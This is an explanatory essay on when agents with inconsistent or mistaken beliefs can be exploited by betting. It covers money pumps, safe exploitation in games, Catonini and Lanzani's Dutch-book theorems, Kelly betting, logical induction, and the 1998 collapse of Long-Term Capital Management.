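An agent that is merely unsure of its own credences becomes safe from exploitation if the exploiter must choose all its bets in advance and can't react to what the agent does. The agent's opinion tomorrow will be either the same as today's or certain and correct, so it does at least as well by deciding tomorrow as by deciding today.

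Zollman and Dorst contrast this agent with an "unstable" one, which knows its own credences but will come to take seriously something it now rules out. Today it is sure that if the coin lands heads, it will become certain of heads. Tomorrow, if the coin has landed tails, it will think there is a 50% chance that the coin landed heads and it failed to notice. Two bets fixed in advance are enough to exploit it.

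| Bet | Heads, and the agent is certain | Heads, but the agent is unsure | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's | 0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Agent's total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

The agent gives the middle column no chance, so it accepts the first bet. If it is unsure tomorrow, it will give that column a 50% chance and so accept the second bet.

All these books assume that the agent reliably acts on its credences. Zollman and Dorst consider what happens if there is noise between the two, as in many cognitive science models. For instance, an agent that values tickets on heads and on tails at 75 cents each may waver and buy only one. The exploiter then wins 75 cents or loses 25, depending on the coin, instead of making a certain 50, though the agent still loses on average. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging such an agent by its underlying dispositions, with the noise removed.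 That would preserve the distinction between coherent and incoherent agents, but the exploiter would still have to trade with the noisy agent.

### Foresight, plans and second thoughts

An agent that looks ahead avoids the simplest money pumps but not the upfront ones, where it pays because it trusts itself to act on its preferences at the later offers. The upfront pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* requires this trust only at points the agent can reach without having made an irrational choice. It therefore avoids the objection that an agent that has already chosen badly has no reason to expect to choose better next time.

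Looking ahead also protects agents with coherent preferences. Suppose an agent is offered an endless series of gifts, each larger than the last, but must return everything and pay a fee if it accepts them all. Each gift seems worth taking, so some critics conclude that money-pump arguments would imply that everyone is irrational. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require an agent to accept every gift. An agent that expected to do so would foresee the fee and refuse the first one.

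A second defence is to make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The professor with cyclic preferences could resolve to refuse every offer from the dean, and would lose nothing. Gustafsson examines several accounts of how this might work and objects to each. If the professor keeps to the plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, that choice is irrational when it is made. If making the plan changes the professor's preferences, the cyclic preferences are gone, and the money-pump argument has succeeded. If the plan makes it impossible to accept later offers, the professor is using an option that wasn't in the original problem, and the exploiter could choose a case where that option isn't worth taking.

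The professor might instead care about keeping resolutions, or about not being pumped, for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational as well. By the time of the last offer, the chance to keep the first contract for free is gone, and the professor should treat it as a sunk cost.

Even if Gustafsson is right on every count, the dean gets nothing from a professor who stubbornly says no. Gustafsson accepts this, and says he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as working schemes. He is untroubled by evidence that people don't let anyone pump them repeatedly. People who change their preferences after a loss stop providing the exploiter with income, but in his view they have learned the lesson of the argument.

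Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, questions whether a losing series of choices shows any irrationality. He compares an agent at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best by their own lights and end up with a result they both dislike. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman gives $50,000 to left-wing causes, knowing that at 60 he will be a conservative and give $50,000 to the other side. At both ages he would prefer that neither donation be made. Hedden argues that a person can only choose what to decide now, so rationality applies to each decision and not to the series. Gustafsson answers that the prisoners reach a bad result because they want different things, whereas an agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout and should be able to cooperate with itself.

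Hedden's argument would not affect the exploiter's profits, which require only that the agent act on its own preferences at each time. The exploiter makes no profit if the agent can bind its later self, as the nobleman could with an enforceable promise not to donate at 60.

The simplest defence is to refuse to trade. The exploiter only misses an opportunity if the agent refuses from the beginning, but can lose a lot of money if the agent refuses halfway through, as in the pump for independence.

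Finding a book by trial and error, as Catonini and Lanzani suggest, works well when failed attempts are cheap. But in a book over time, the exploiter discovers a mistake only after it has taken a position. Suppose it tries the Lewis–Teller bets on many agents, and on learning E, half of them lower their price to 40 cents while the other half raise it to 80. If E is true half the time, the exploiter gains an average of 10 cents from each agent in the first group and loses the same amount to each in the second. It makes money only if it guesses the direction of the change correctly more than half the time.

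The exploiter can improve its guess with a small test. In another of Zollman and Dorst's schemes, the exploiter buys ten tickets on heads for $5 before the coin toss, then offers one back for 99 cents the next day. If the agent accepts, the exploiter learns that the coin landed heads and that the other nine tickets will pay. If the agent refuses, the exploiter learns that the coin landed tails and sells the agent twenty tickets at 50 cents each. The exploiter makes about $5 either way, unless the agent also infers from its own refusal that the coin landed tails.

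### Exploiting an opponent in a game

Game theorists face the same problem when they try to profit from a weak opponent. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with probability one third. A player who does this needs no model of the opponent, but will only break even on average, however badly the opponent plays.

Suppose the exploiter believes that the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 25 cents a round. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the exploiter loses $1 a round, and each loss cancels the average profit from four earlier rounds. The opponent may even have played rock often to lure the exploiter into always playing paper.

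Exploiters commonly build such models by counting past moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order. The counts are equal, as they would be for an equilibrium player, although anyone who noticed the pattern could win every round. Counts can also suggest a weakness that isn't there. A player who chooses each move with equal probability will play rock at least half the time in about 18% of 12-round matches. The paper advises continuing to play the equilibrium strategy unless the opponent's moves are clearly far from it.

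The exploiter can also compromise by playing paper in a fifth of rounds and choosing at random in the rest. On average, it then gains 5 cents a round when its model is right and loses at most 20 cents a round when it is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyses this trade-off in matching pennies, where one player wins $1 if two coins match and loses $1 if they don't. Against an opponent who always shows the same side, a player who follows a prediction with probability λ and otherwise plays at random earns an average of λ dollars a round if the prediction is right and loses λ if it is wrong. The best reply would earn $1 a round, so the player falls short by 1 − λ dollars if the prediction is right and 1 + λ if it is wrong. No strategy reduces one of these shortfalls without increasing the other.

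*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a method called a restricted Nash response, in which the exploiter assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays the best possible reply to the exploiter. In some games, certain values of *p* make the exploiter much less vulnerable and reduce its profit only slightly.

A stricter standard is to exploit the opponent while guaranteeing, on average, at least what equilibrium play would earn. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, call this safe opponent exploitation. It is impossible in rock-paper-scissors because, as soon as the exploiter favours one move, the opponent might play the best reply and then play at random for ever. The exploiter would then earn less on average than from equilibrium play.

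But suppose the game had a fourth move that always lost $1 to the other three. If the opponent played it, the exploiter could risk the dollar it won on one round of paper and, even if it lost, be no worse off than when it started. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015) studied repeated games of this kind. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes the exploiter in their work as having an explicit safety allowance that depends on its model of the opponent and the history of the match. The 2026 paper's own method uses counts of the opponent's moves to propose an exploit, then calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that exploit before deciding whether to use it.

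In games as large as no-limit poker, players can only approximate an equilibrium strategy, so the exploiter may not have a safe strategy. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee the exploiter only the worst average result it could get with its approximate strategy. The exploiter can then take advantage of an opponent's mistakes without risking more than it already would with that strategy.

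## Can a coherent agent with wrong beliefs be exploited?

An agent can bet coherently, revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and still lose money steadily because it misreads the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, where a hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. An agent can apply the rule correctly but use the wrong likelihoods.

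### A barometer read backwards

Suppose an agent looks at a barometer each evening and then bets on the next day's weather. A low reading comes before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days, and a high reading comes before the rest. The agent believes the reverse, that a low reading comes before 20% of wet days and 80% of dry days. Before it looks, it considers wet and dry equally likely.

After a low reading, the agent is 80% sure of a dry day, so it accepts a bet that pays $1 if the day is dry and loses $1 if it is wet. After a high reading, it accepts the reverse bet. If tomorrow will be wet, the agent has an 80% chance of seeing a low reading and losing $1, and a 20% chance of seeing a high reading and winning $1. It loses 60 cents on average, and its average loss is the same if tomorrow will be dry.

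| Tomorrow | Agent's payoff after a low reading | Agent's payoff after a high reading | Average with the true likelihoods | Average with the agent's likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | −$1 | +$1 | −60¢ | +60¢ |
| Dry | +$1 | −$1 | −60¢ | +60¢ |

If a low reading comes before a wet day with probability *q*, and a high reading comes before a dry day with the same probability, the agent's average payoff is 1 − 2*q* dollars in both kinds of weather. The agent believes *q* is 0.2, which would make the average payoff +60 cents, but it is −60 cents when *q* is 0.8.

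The exploiter needs to know which barometer reading indicates rain, but not how often it rains. Even then, its profit isn't guaranteed, because it loses a dollar whenever the reading is misleading. The agent expects to gain 60 cents whatever the weather, so each side thinks it is exploiting the other.

### Protection from sure loss and from expected loss

The barometer bets are a small case of the problem Catonini and Lanzani study. In their set-up, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and each state fixes the probability of every possible sequence of observations. The states themselves have no objective probabilities. After each observation, the exploiter can offer the agent a bet on the state, and the agent accepts if the bet has a positive expected payoff under its current beliefs.

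In this setting, a deterministic Dutch book is a set of bets that never makes the agent money, whatever the state and observation, and loses it money in at least one case. In the wider sense, the exploiter averages the agent's payoffs in each state, weighting them by how likely the observations are in that state. The bets are a Dutch book if this average is never positive and is negative for at least one state. The barometer bets are a Dutch book only in this wider sense.

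Their first theorem states that an agent is safe from deterministic Dutch books exactly when each of its beliefs is a weighted average of the beliefs it might hold next. This extends Pettigrew's result about today's and tomorrow's credences to learning over many steps. Any agent that follows Bayes' rule meets the condition, even if its likelihoods are wrong. For example, the barometer agent gives rain a 50% chance now and will give it either 20% or 80% tonight. To be sure of a profit, an exploiter would need the agent's price for rain tickets to rise after either reading, or to fall after either reading. Instead, it will rise after one reading and fall after the other, because 50% lies between 20% and 80%.

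A wrong belief does allow a sure profit when the agent thinks an impossible event might happen. In Catonini and Lanzani's running example, Larry takes the first bus that comes on New Year's Eve, hoping it will go to the fireworks, which may be at the square, the marina or the park. If Larry stood in an empty square and still thought the fireworks might be there, an exploiter could sell him worthless tickets that pay only if the fireworks are at the square. The exploiter has to be right about what is impossible, as a trader does when it sells an option it thinks cannot pay.

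Under the second theorem, an agent is safe from the wider kind of Dutch book exactly when all its beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from a single prior and the correct likelihoods. Any prior is allowed, because the states have no true probabilities that could make it wrong.

The exploiter can test an agent by working backwards from its odds to the prior that would justify them. After a low reading, the barometer agent gives odds of 4 to 1 on a dry day. A low reading actually favours a wet day by 4 to 1, so someone who understood barometers would give those odds only if they had started at 16 to 1 on dry. By the same reasoning, the agent's odds after a high reading require starting odds of 16 to 1 on wet. No single prior fits both, and the exploiter profits from this contradiction.

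Larry's case shows that an agent with correct likelihoods can still be exploited if his beliefs don't come from a prior. Larry knows that each of the three buses is equally likely to come first, wherever the fireworks are. But whenever he arrives and finds nothing, he regrets missing the previous bus and becomes 75% sure that it went to the right place. The exploiter then offers him a bet that wins $9 if he is right about that and loses $10 if he is wrong. Wherever the fireworks are, Larry is equally likely to see them, win $9 or lose $10, so he loses 33 cents on average. No prior fits his opinions, because it would have to make the square likelier than the park, the park likelier than the marina, and the marina likelier than the square, a cycle like the one in the professor's preferences.

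The prior also has to cover surprises, since an agent may start out certain of one state and then see something that rules it out. Catonini and Lanzani therefore allow the prior to be lexicographic, meaning a ranked list of probability distributions that together cover every state. The agent updates the first distribution on the list that allows for what it has seen. If it made up a new opinion after each surprise instead, those opinions could form a cycle like Larry's.

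An agent sees only one barometer reading a night, but an exploiter can collect close to the agent's average loss over readings by betting with many such agents in separate places, or with one agent on many nights. The exploiter can also sell the agent both conditional bets before the reading. Critics of Dutch books often object that an agent would notice the trap if it saw all the bets together, but the barometer agent would still expect to gain 60 cents however long it studied both bets.

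### How wrong the exploiter may be

With $1 stakes, the exploiter profits on average if *q* is above 50%. It can lower this threshold by changing the stakes. After a low reading, the agent is confident enough of a dry day to risk $3.99 to win $1, and after a high reading it will accept the same odds on a wet day. These bets lose the agent money on average in both kinds of weather if *q* is above about 20%, the agent's own figure. The exploiter therefore needs to know only that the agent has *q* too low. Someone betting against Agent B's rain ticket likewise needed only to be on the correct side of its price.

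Catonini and Lanzani prove a general rule for how wrong the exploiter's relative likelihoods can be. Let *F* be the size of the agent's contradiction, expressed as a factor, and let *n* be the number of comparisons needed to expose it. The exploiter can choose bets that remain a Dutch book as long as its relative likelihoods are wrong by a factor of less than the *n*th root of *F*. The barometer agent's two implied priors are 16 to 1 on dry and 16 to 1 on wet, so *F* is 256, and exposing the contradiction takes two comparisons.

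For the barometer, that is the square root of 256, or 16. The exploiter thinks a low reading is four times as likely as a high one before a wet day. If the real ratio were one sixteenth of that, a low reading would be only a quarter as likely as a high one, and the agent would be right.

Larry gives odds of 3 to 1 at each of three places, so his contradiction is a factor of 27, or a factor of 3 per bet when spread evenly over three bets. The exploiter has less room for error here, because the contradiction is smaller and the exploiter has to be roughly right about all three bets.

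### The venture capitalist's two offers

Catonini and Lanzani apply their theorem to correlation neglect, the mistake of treating related pieces of evidence as independent. In their example, a startup is either good or bad and tries to reach a series of milestones, and successes and failures tend to come in streaks. A good startup has a two-thirds chance of reaching the first milestone. After that, its chance is three quarters if it reached the previous milestone and one half if it didn't. For a bad startup, the corresponding chances are one third, one half and one quarter.

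The startup overlooks the streaks. It believes that a good startup has a two-thirds chance at every milestone and a bad one has a one-third chance, and it begins by thinking itself equally likely to be either. With the paper's values scaled up, suppose that a good startup is worth $2 million and a bad one $1 million. A venture capitalist plans two offers:

- If the startup succeeds, fails twice and then succeeds, the venture capitalist will offer to buy it for $1.53 million. The startup thinks that two successes and two failures cancel out, values itself at $1.5 million and sells.
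- If the startup succeeds four times in a row, the venture capitalist will offer a cheap loan that saves it $30,000. If the startup turns out to be bad, the venture capitalist gets half of it, worth $500,000. The startup thinks it has only a 1 in 17 chance of being bad, so it expects the risk to cost it about $29,400, and it accepts.

The plan costs a good startup about $11,000 and a bad one about $3,000, averaged over all possible results, so the venture capitalist profits on average whatever the proportion of good startups. Its profit comes mainly from buying good startups after mixed results and lending to bad ones after a lucky streak.

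A startup that understood streaks might accept one of these offers, but not both. It would sell at $1.53 million only if it had initially put its chance of being good below 46%, and it would take the loan only if it had initially put that chance above 70%.

The startup might never discover its mistake. A good startup reaches two thirds of its milestones in the long run, as its model predicts. Its beliefs about whether it is good also converge on the truth. Under most theories of how people abandon wrong models, such an agent has no reason to change, even though the venture capitalist profits from how it reacts along the way.

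### A resemblance to statistical arbitrage

The barometer bets have the same structure as Bondarenko's statistical arbitrage, a strategy that at least breaks even on average in each final state. Tomorrow's weather is the final state, and the barometer reading is the path to it. In both cases the exploiter needs to know the relative chances of the paths to each final state, but not the chances of the final states.

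The conditions that prevent a profit also match. Under Bondarenko's condition, prices may imply the wrong probabilities for the final states, but must imply the correct probability of each path given the final state. Catonini and Lanzani's second theorem places the same condition on an agent, which may have any prior but needs the correct likelihoods. For the agent, the condition is necessary and sufficient, but Rein and colleagues' counterexample shows that a market can violate it without offering a statistical arbitrage.

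The exploiter also has to predict how the agent will respond to each reading. Suppose the agent takes the $1 bets after low readings but refuses to bet after high ones. The exploiter then gains 80 cents on average before a wet day and loses 20 cents on average before a dry one. It makes money on average only if the chance of rain is above 20%, so it needs to estimate that chance.

### Betting again and again

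Over many rounds, the size of the exploiter's bets matters as well as the side it takes. Agent B trades rain tickets at 60 cents and dry tickets at 40. Suppose an exploiter thinks rain is 50% likely every day and wants its wealth to compound as fast as possible. It should maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, a rule known as the Kelly criterion.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that each round multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by the probability the bettor gave to the outcome, divided by the market's price for it. Here the exploiter bets a sixth of its wealth on a dry day, so if it has $60, it buys 25 dry tickets for $10. A dry day leaves it with $75, or 0.5/0.4 times its starting wealth, and a wet day leaves it with $50, or 0.5/0.6 times its starting wealth.

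If the true chance of rain is *t*, the logarithm of the exploiter's wealth grows each day by an average of

*t* × ln(0.5/0.6) + (1 − *t*) × ln(0.5/0.4).

When *t* is 0.5, this is about 0.020, or growth of 2% a day. The average is zero when *t* is about 0.55, and above that the exploiter's wealth shrinks.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence explains where this threshold lies. It measures how far a probability *s* is from the true probability *t*:

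D(*t*, *s*) = *t* × ln(*t*/*s*) + (1 − *t*) × ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*)).

It is zero when *s* equals *t* and positive otherwise. Let *b* be the exploiter's probability of rain and *p* the agent's price. The logarithm of *b*/*p* equals the logarithm of *t*/*p* minus the logarithm of *t*/*b*, and the same holds for the terms for a dry day. The average growth is therefore

D(*t*, *p*) − D(*t*, *b*).

The first term is the agent's error and the second is the exploiter's. The exploiter's wealth grows in the long run only if its probability is closer to the truth than the agent's, and a true probability of about 55% is equally far from 50% and 60%.

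| True chance of rain | Average gain from selling one rain ticket | Growth per day with full Kelly bets | Growth per day with half-size bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +10¢ | +2.1% | +1.5% |
| 55% | +5¢ | 0 | +0.5% |
| 58% | +2¢ | −1.2% | −0.1% |
| 60% | 0 | −2.0% | −0.5% |

If the true chance is 58%, the exploiter is right that B's price for rain is too high, and it would make money on average by selling one ticket a day. But it overestimates its advantage and bets too much. Its wealth almost certainly falls towards zero, although its expected wealth rises by 0.8% a day because of a tiny and shrinking chance of an enormous fortune.

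Betting less gives the exploiter some protection against its own errors. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a bettor who stakes a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average of its own probability and the market's price. An exploiter that halves its bets therefore acts as if it believed rain were 55% likely. It keeps three quarters of the growth if its original belief is right, and the chance of rain at which it breaks even rises from 55% to about 57.5%.

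A bettor who doesn't compound its stakes can profit even when its estimates are worse than the market's. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, attribute this to the market taker's advantage of choosing which side of a quoted price to trade on. They argue that a trader should train its model to make different errors from the market's, even if this makes it less accurate.

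For instance, suppose an agent's prices are always 2 cents too high or 2 cents too low. The exploiter's estimates are equally likely to be 10 cents too low, exactly right or 10 cents too high, whichever way the agent is wrong. When the agent's price is 2 cents too high, the exploiter correctly sells in two cases out of three and wrongly buys in the third. It makes an average of two thirds of a cent per ticket, although its estimates are much less accurate than the agent's. The agent could remove this profit by buying for one cent less and selling for one cent more.

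### Wealth as evidence

The exploiter can use the Kelly strategy to test B's prices without knowing the true chance of rain, because its final wealth depends only on how many days are wet. If it starts with $1, which is the most it can lose, it ends with $7.70 if 50 of the next 100 days are wet, or 13 cents if 60 are.

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability on games of this kind, beginning with their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*. One player, Forecaster, announces prices. A second, Skeptic, bets at those prices without ever risking more than its starting money, and a third, Reality, decides what happens. In this theory, the law of large numbers becomes the claim that Skeptic has a strategy that makes it infinitely rich unless the average outcome matches the average price in the long run.

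For example, suppose Skeptic splits its dollar between two Kelly bettors, one who thinks the chance of rain is 50% and one who thinks it is 70%. At B's price of 60 cents, Skeptic's wealth grows without limit if the proportion of wet days settles below 55% or above about 65%. To exploit smaller errors, Skeptic can divide the dollar among an endless list of bettors with beliefs closer and closer to 60%, giving each a smaller share than the last. Each bettor can lose only its own share, so Skeptic can lose at most $1, but its gain is unlimited if even one bettor's wealth grows without limit.

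Skeptic's wealth measures the evidence against Forecaster. If the prices are the true probabilities, the chance that Skeptic ever multiplies its money by 100 is at most 1%. Turning $1 into $7.70 is therefore some evidence against B's prices, but not overwhelming.

By the same reasoning, Skeptic can exploit a forecaster that is persistently miscalibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the events to which it gives a 60% chance happen. The barometer agent says "80% dry" after every low reading, but if wet and dry days are equally common, only 20% of those days are dry. Someone who records its forecasts and the outcomes can learn to bet against it without knowing anything about barometers.

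Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster safe from exploitation. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who notices the pattern can win every bet. To be safe, the forecaster has to be calibrated on every selection of days that a bettor might pick in advance, such as the even-numbered days.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' market shows how prices can protect against exploitation by a known list of Kelly bettors. The market price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. At that price, every purchase by one bettor matches a sale by another, so the total amount of money stays the same. A bettor who starts with 1% of the total can therefore never multiply its money by more than 100, whatever the outcomes. If its money grew by 2% a day, it would reach that limit in about 226 days, so the market's prices can't stay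 that much less accurate than the bettor's beliefs for longer.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) try to extend this protection from a finite list of bettors to every bettor that a computer could reasonably run. They study uncertainty about mathematics, which creates a special difficulty for Dutch-book arguments. Perfect coherence requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, including the digits of π that nobody has calculated. An exploiter who has worked out a single fact that the agent hasn't can therefore make a Dutch book against it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, presents it as a partial solution to this problem.

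In the theory, the agent announces a price each day for a share in every sentence of a formal language. A share works like a $1 ticket on its sentence. A separate process publishes proved theorems over time. Each trader sees the day's prices and places orders, and must compute its strategy in time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days elapsed.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is still consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the agent's prices if, over all days and all these assignments, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

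Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the statement is proved, the trader might lose everything it has spent. After that, each share it buys for 50 cents is certain to be worth $1, so its gains can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

A trader can profit without any of its shares paying out. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If the process then outputs a proof that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10 and cost $5, even if nobody can ever prove either sentence separately.

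The test uses no probabilities for the outcomes, but it is stricter than de Finetti's because a trader can exploit the agent without a guaranteed gain. If the price of a sentence that nobody will ever prove or refute falls towards zero, a trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 or less, another at 12.5 or less, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but the amount its shares would be worth if the sentence were true grows without limit. This counts as exploiting the agent, even though the trader has no reason to believe the sentence. An agent that passes the test can therefore never become certain about a question that its axioms leave open. This resembles Shimony's stricter test, under which an agent mustn't be certain of anything that might be false.

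The limit on losses also matters. If a price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader that repeatedly buys one share at 40 and sells it at 60 exploits the agent. A trader that buys 10 shares on the first swing, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third may also make money each time, but it doesn't count as an exploiter, because its possible losses grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can pass the test. Each day, the program combines a growing list of traders into one "trading firm". It limits each trader's losses and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. The method works only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise no price would be safe for a sentence like "my price is below 50 cents", which traders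 would buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above.

An agent that passes has many of the qualities of a good reasoner. Its prices converge, and in the limit they are coherent. If it can find no pattern in the distant digits of π, it learns to give each one a 10% chance of being a 7.

It is also well calibrated if the proportion of true sentences among those it prices near 80% converges, in which case that proportion converges to about 80%. But it may not converge. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π makes each block entirely true or entirely false. The right price is 50%, yet after a true block, at least 90% of the sentences so far may have been true. The agent then looks badly calibrated, but no trader can exploit it without knowing whether the next block will be true.

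### Faster exploiters and early losses

The criterion does not protect an agent from anyone who can compute more than the traders it covers. An agent that prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents will lose money to someone with a computer that can calculate the digit in time. Garrabrant and colleagues could include slower, more powerful traders, but the agent would then need more computing power too. Zollman and Dorst would treat such a loss as only weak evidence that the agent is irrational.

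Having to wait for the long run is a more serious limitation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long an agent that passes will take to give every provable sentence a price close to $1. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable, by waiting that long and checking the price, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

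An agent's prices on any finite number of days also don't affect whether it meets the criterion. It can price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for the first million days and still pass, as long as its later prices are good enough. Anyone who bought a share on one of those days would make a sure 50 cents once the agent paid up. So an agent can meet the criterion and still be open, for thousands of years, to the model-free exploitation that de Finetti's test was designed to detect.

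## Why did Long-Term Capital Management fail if its trades were arbitrage?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. It looked for prices that were inconsistent with each other and bet that they would become consistent again. This strategy worked very well for four years. In 1998, however, the fund lost more than 90% of its capital, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

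Much of what outsiders know about LTCM's trades comes from *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie 2006), a sociologist's study that draws on interviews with the fund's partners and rivals and on a Harvard case study by André Perold.

### The fund

John Meriwether recruited several traders to LTCM from the celebrated bond group he had led at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. The fund began trading in February 1994. Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on option prices, were also partners. Most of the fund's money came from banks and other financial institutions.

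MacKenzie describes the strategy as exploiting price differences that were certain, or very likely, to be temporary. One such trade, dating from the Salomon years, relied on the small premium investors pay for the newest US government bonds because they are the easiest to sell. The premium fades as newer bonds replace them, so a trader can borrow and sell the newest bond and buy a slightly older one. A general rise or fall in interest rates affects both bonds about equally, so the trader is betting only that the premium will fade.

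LTCM earned 28.1% before fees in its first eleven months, 59.0% in 1995 and 61.5% in 1996. After fees, investors received 19.9%, 42.8% and 40.8%. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, gives similar figures for 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% for 1997.

### A swap trade, step by step

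Many of LTCM's trades used interest-rate swaps. In a swap, one party pays a fixed rate of interest on an agreed sum and the other pays a floating rate that follows the market. The parties never exchange the sum. The swap spread is the gap between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield on a government bond of similar length. LTCM considered a spread of about 0.3 percentage points normal for dollar swaps.

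MacKenzie's example is a $5 billion position that would gain if the swap spread rose. With invented interest rates, a trade of this kind works as follows:

1. The trader buys government bonds that yield 6%. The money comes almost entirely from repo, a short-term loan secured on the bonds, at a floating rate that is now 5.2%.
2. The trader also enters a swap, paying a fixed 6.3% and receiving a floating rate that is now 5.7%.
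3. The bonds earn 0.8 points more than the loan costs, and the swap costs 0.6 points more than it brings in. The trader keeps 0.2 points, or $10 million a year on $5 billion.

If short-term rates rise, the loan costs more but the swap brings in more. If long-term rates rise, the bonds lose value but the swap gains value, because the trader has locked in a fixed payment below the new market rate. The main remaining risk is a change in the swap spread.

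LTCM needed only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital for the $5 billion position. About $50 million was the "haircut", the part of the price that repo lenders won't lend, and the rest was a reserve against losses. The trade made $35 million within eight months, which was 0.7% of the position but 28% to 35% of that capital.

The same arithmetic applies to losses. An adverse move worth 2% of the position would cost $100 million, equal to the lower estimate of the capital behind it. If the bonds and the swap had ten years to run, their combined value would change by roughly 7% for each percentage-point change in the spread, so an adverse change of about 0.29 points would cause that loss.

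In 1998 LTCM held the opposite position in the United States and lost money when the spread rose. By MacKenzie's figures, the US spread averaged 0.41 points in June and July and 0.64 in September. At the same sensitivity, a $5 billion position would lose about $80 million from that increase. In a McGraw Hill textbook case, which measures the spread against the newest ten-year bond, it reached almost a full point.

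A trader who could hold the position to the end could ignore all of this. The bonds would repay in full, the swap would expire, and the trader would have collected the difference in interest each year. MacKenzie reports that traders saw this as the essence of a convergence trade. The payoff is not quite certain, though, because in the example above the floating rate on the swap has to average more than 0.3 points above the repo rate, and the other party to the swap has to pay.

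A fund with billions in capital could have absorbed a $100 million loss on one trade, provided its other trades were not losing money at the same time.

### Which trades had to pay in the end?

Only some of LTCM's positions had a nearly certain payoff at maturity. The others would pay off only if a spread or volatility returned to its past level, or if some event took place.

| Trade | What would produce the profit | What LTCM had to be right about |
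|---|---|---|
| Swap spreads | Holding the bonds and the swap until they end | Future borrowing costs, and the other party's ability to pay |
| Old and new government bonds | The newest bond losing its premium | Being able to go on borrowing the newest bond |
| Royal Dutch and Shell shares | The price gap between them closing | That something would close it, and when |
| Five-year options on share indices | Share prices swinging less than option prices implied | How volatile shares would be |
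| Mergers | The companies completing the deal | How likely that was |

LTCM's trade in Royal Dutch and Shell shares was close to textbook arbitrage. The two companies split the income of a single business 60 to 40, so their share prices should have had a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch was about 8% too expensive relative to that ratio. LTCM sold it short and bought Shell, expecting a change in British tax law to remove much of the gap. But shares never mature, so the prices did not have to converge by any particular date, and the position cost more to finance than it earned in dividends. The gap passed 17% during the 1998 crisis and disappeared only in the spring of 2001.

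The options trade depended explicitly on a forecast. An option's price implies a volatility, which is the size of the swings in the underlying asset that would justify that price. In 1997, five-year options on the S&P 500 implied a volatility of 20% a year or more, while the index's actual volatility had been 10% to 13% for several years. LTCM sold the options and hedged against the direction of the market. If shares had become much more volatile for five years, LTCM would have lost money even if it had held the trade until the options expired.

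Index options and swap spreads together produced about two thirds of LTCM's losses, so a nearly certain final payoff gave little protection.

### August and September 1998

In August 1997 LTCM had $126 billion of assets and $6.7 billion of capital, a leverage ratio of about 19 to 1. At the end of that year it returned $2.7 billion to investors, which left it with $4.8 billion of capital. It apparently did not reduce its positions, so leverage rose to more than 25 to 1. It also held swaps with a face value of $1.25 trillion according to MacKenzie, or more than $750 billion according to the President's Working Group, though face value only determines the size of the interest payments.

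On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its rouble debt. LTCM had little money in Russia, but frightened investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, which LTCM had typically sold short. On 21 August LTCM lost $550 million as swap spreads jumped and the planned merger of the technology companies Ciena and Tellabs collapsed. Over the month it lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital. It still held about $125 billion of assets, so it now had $54 in assets for each dollar of capital.

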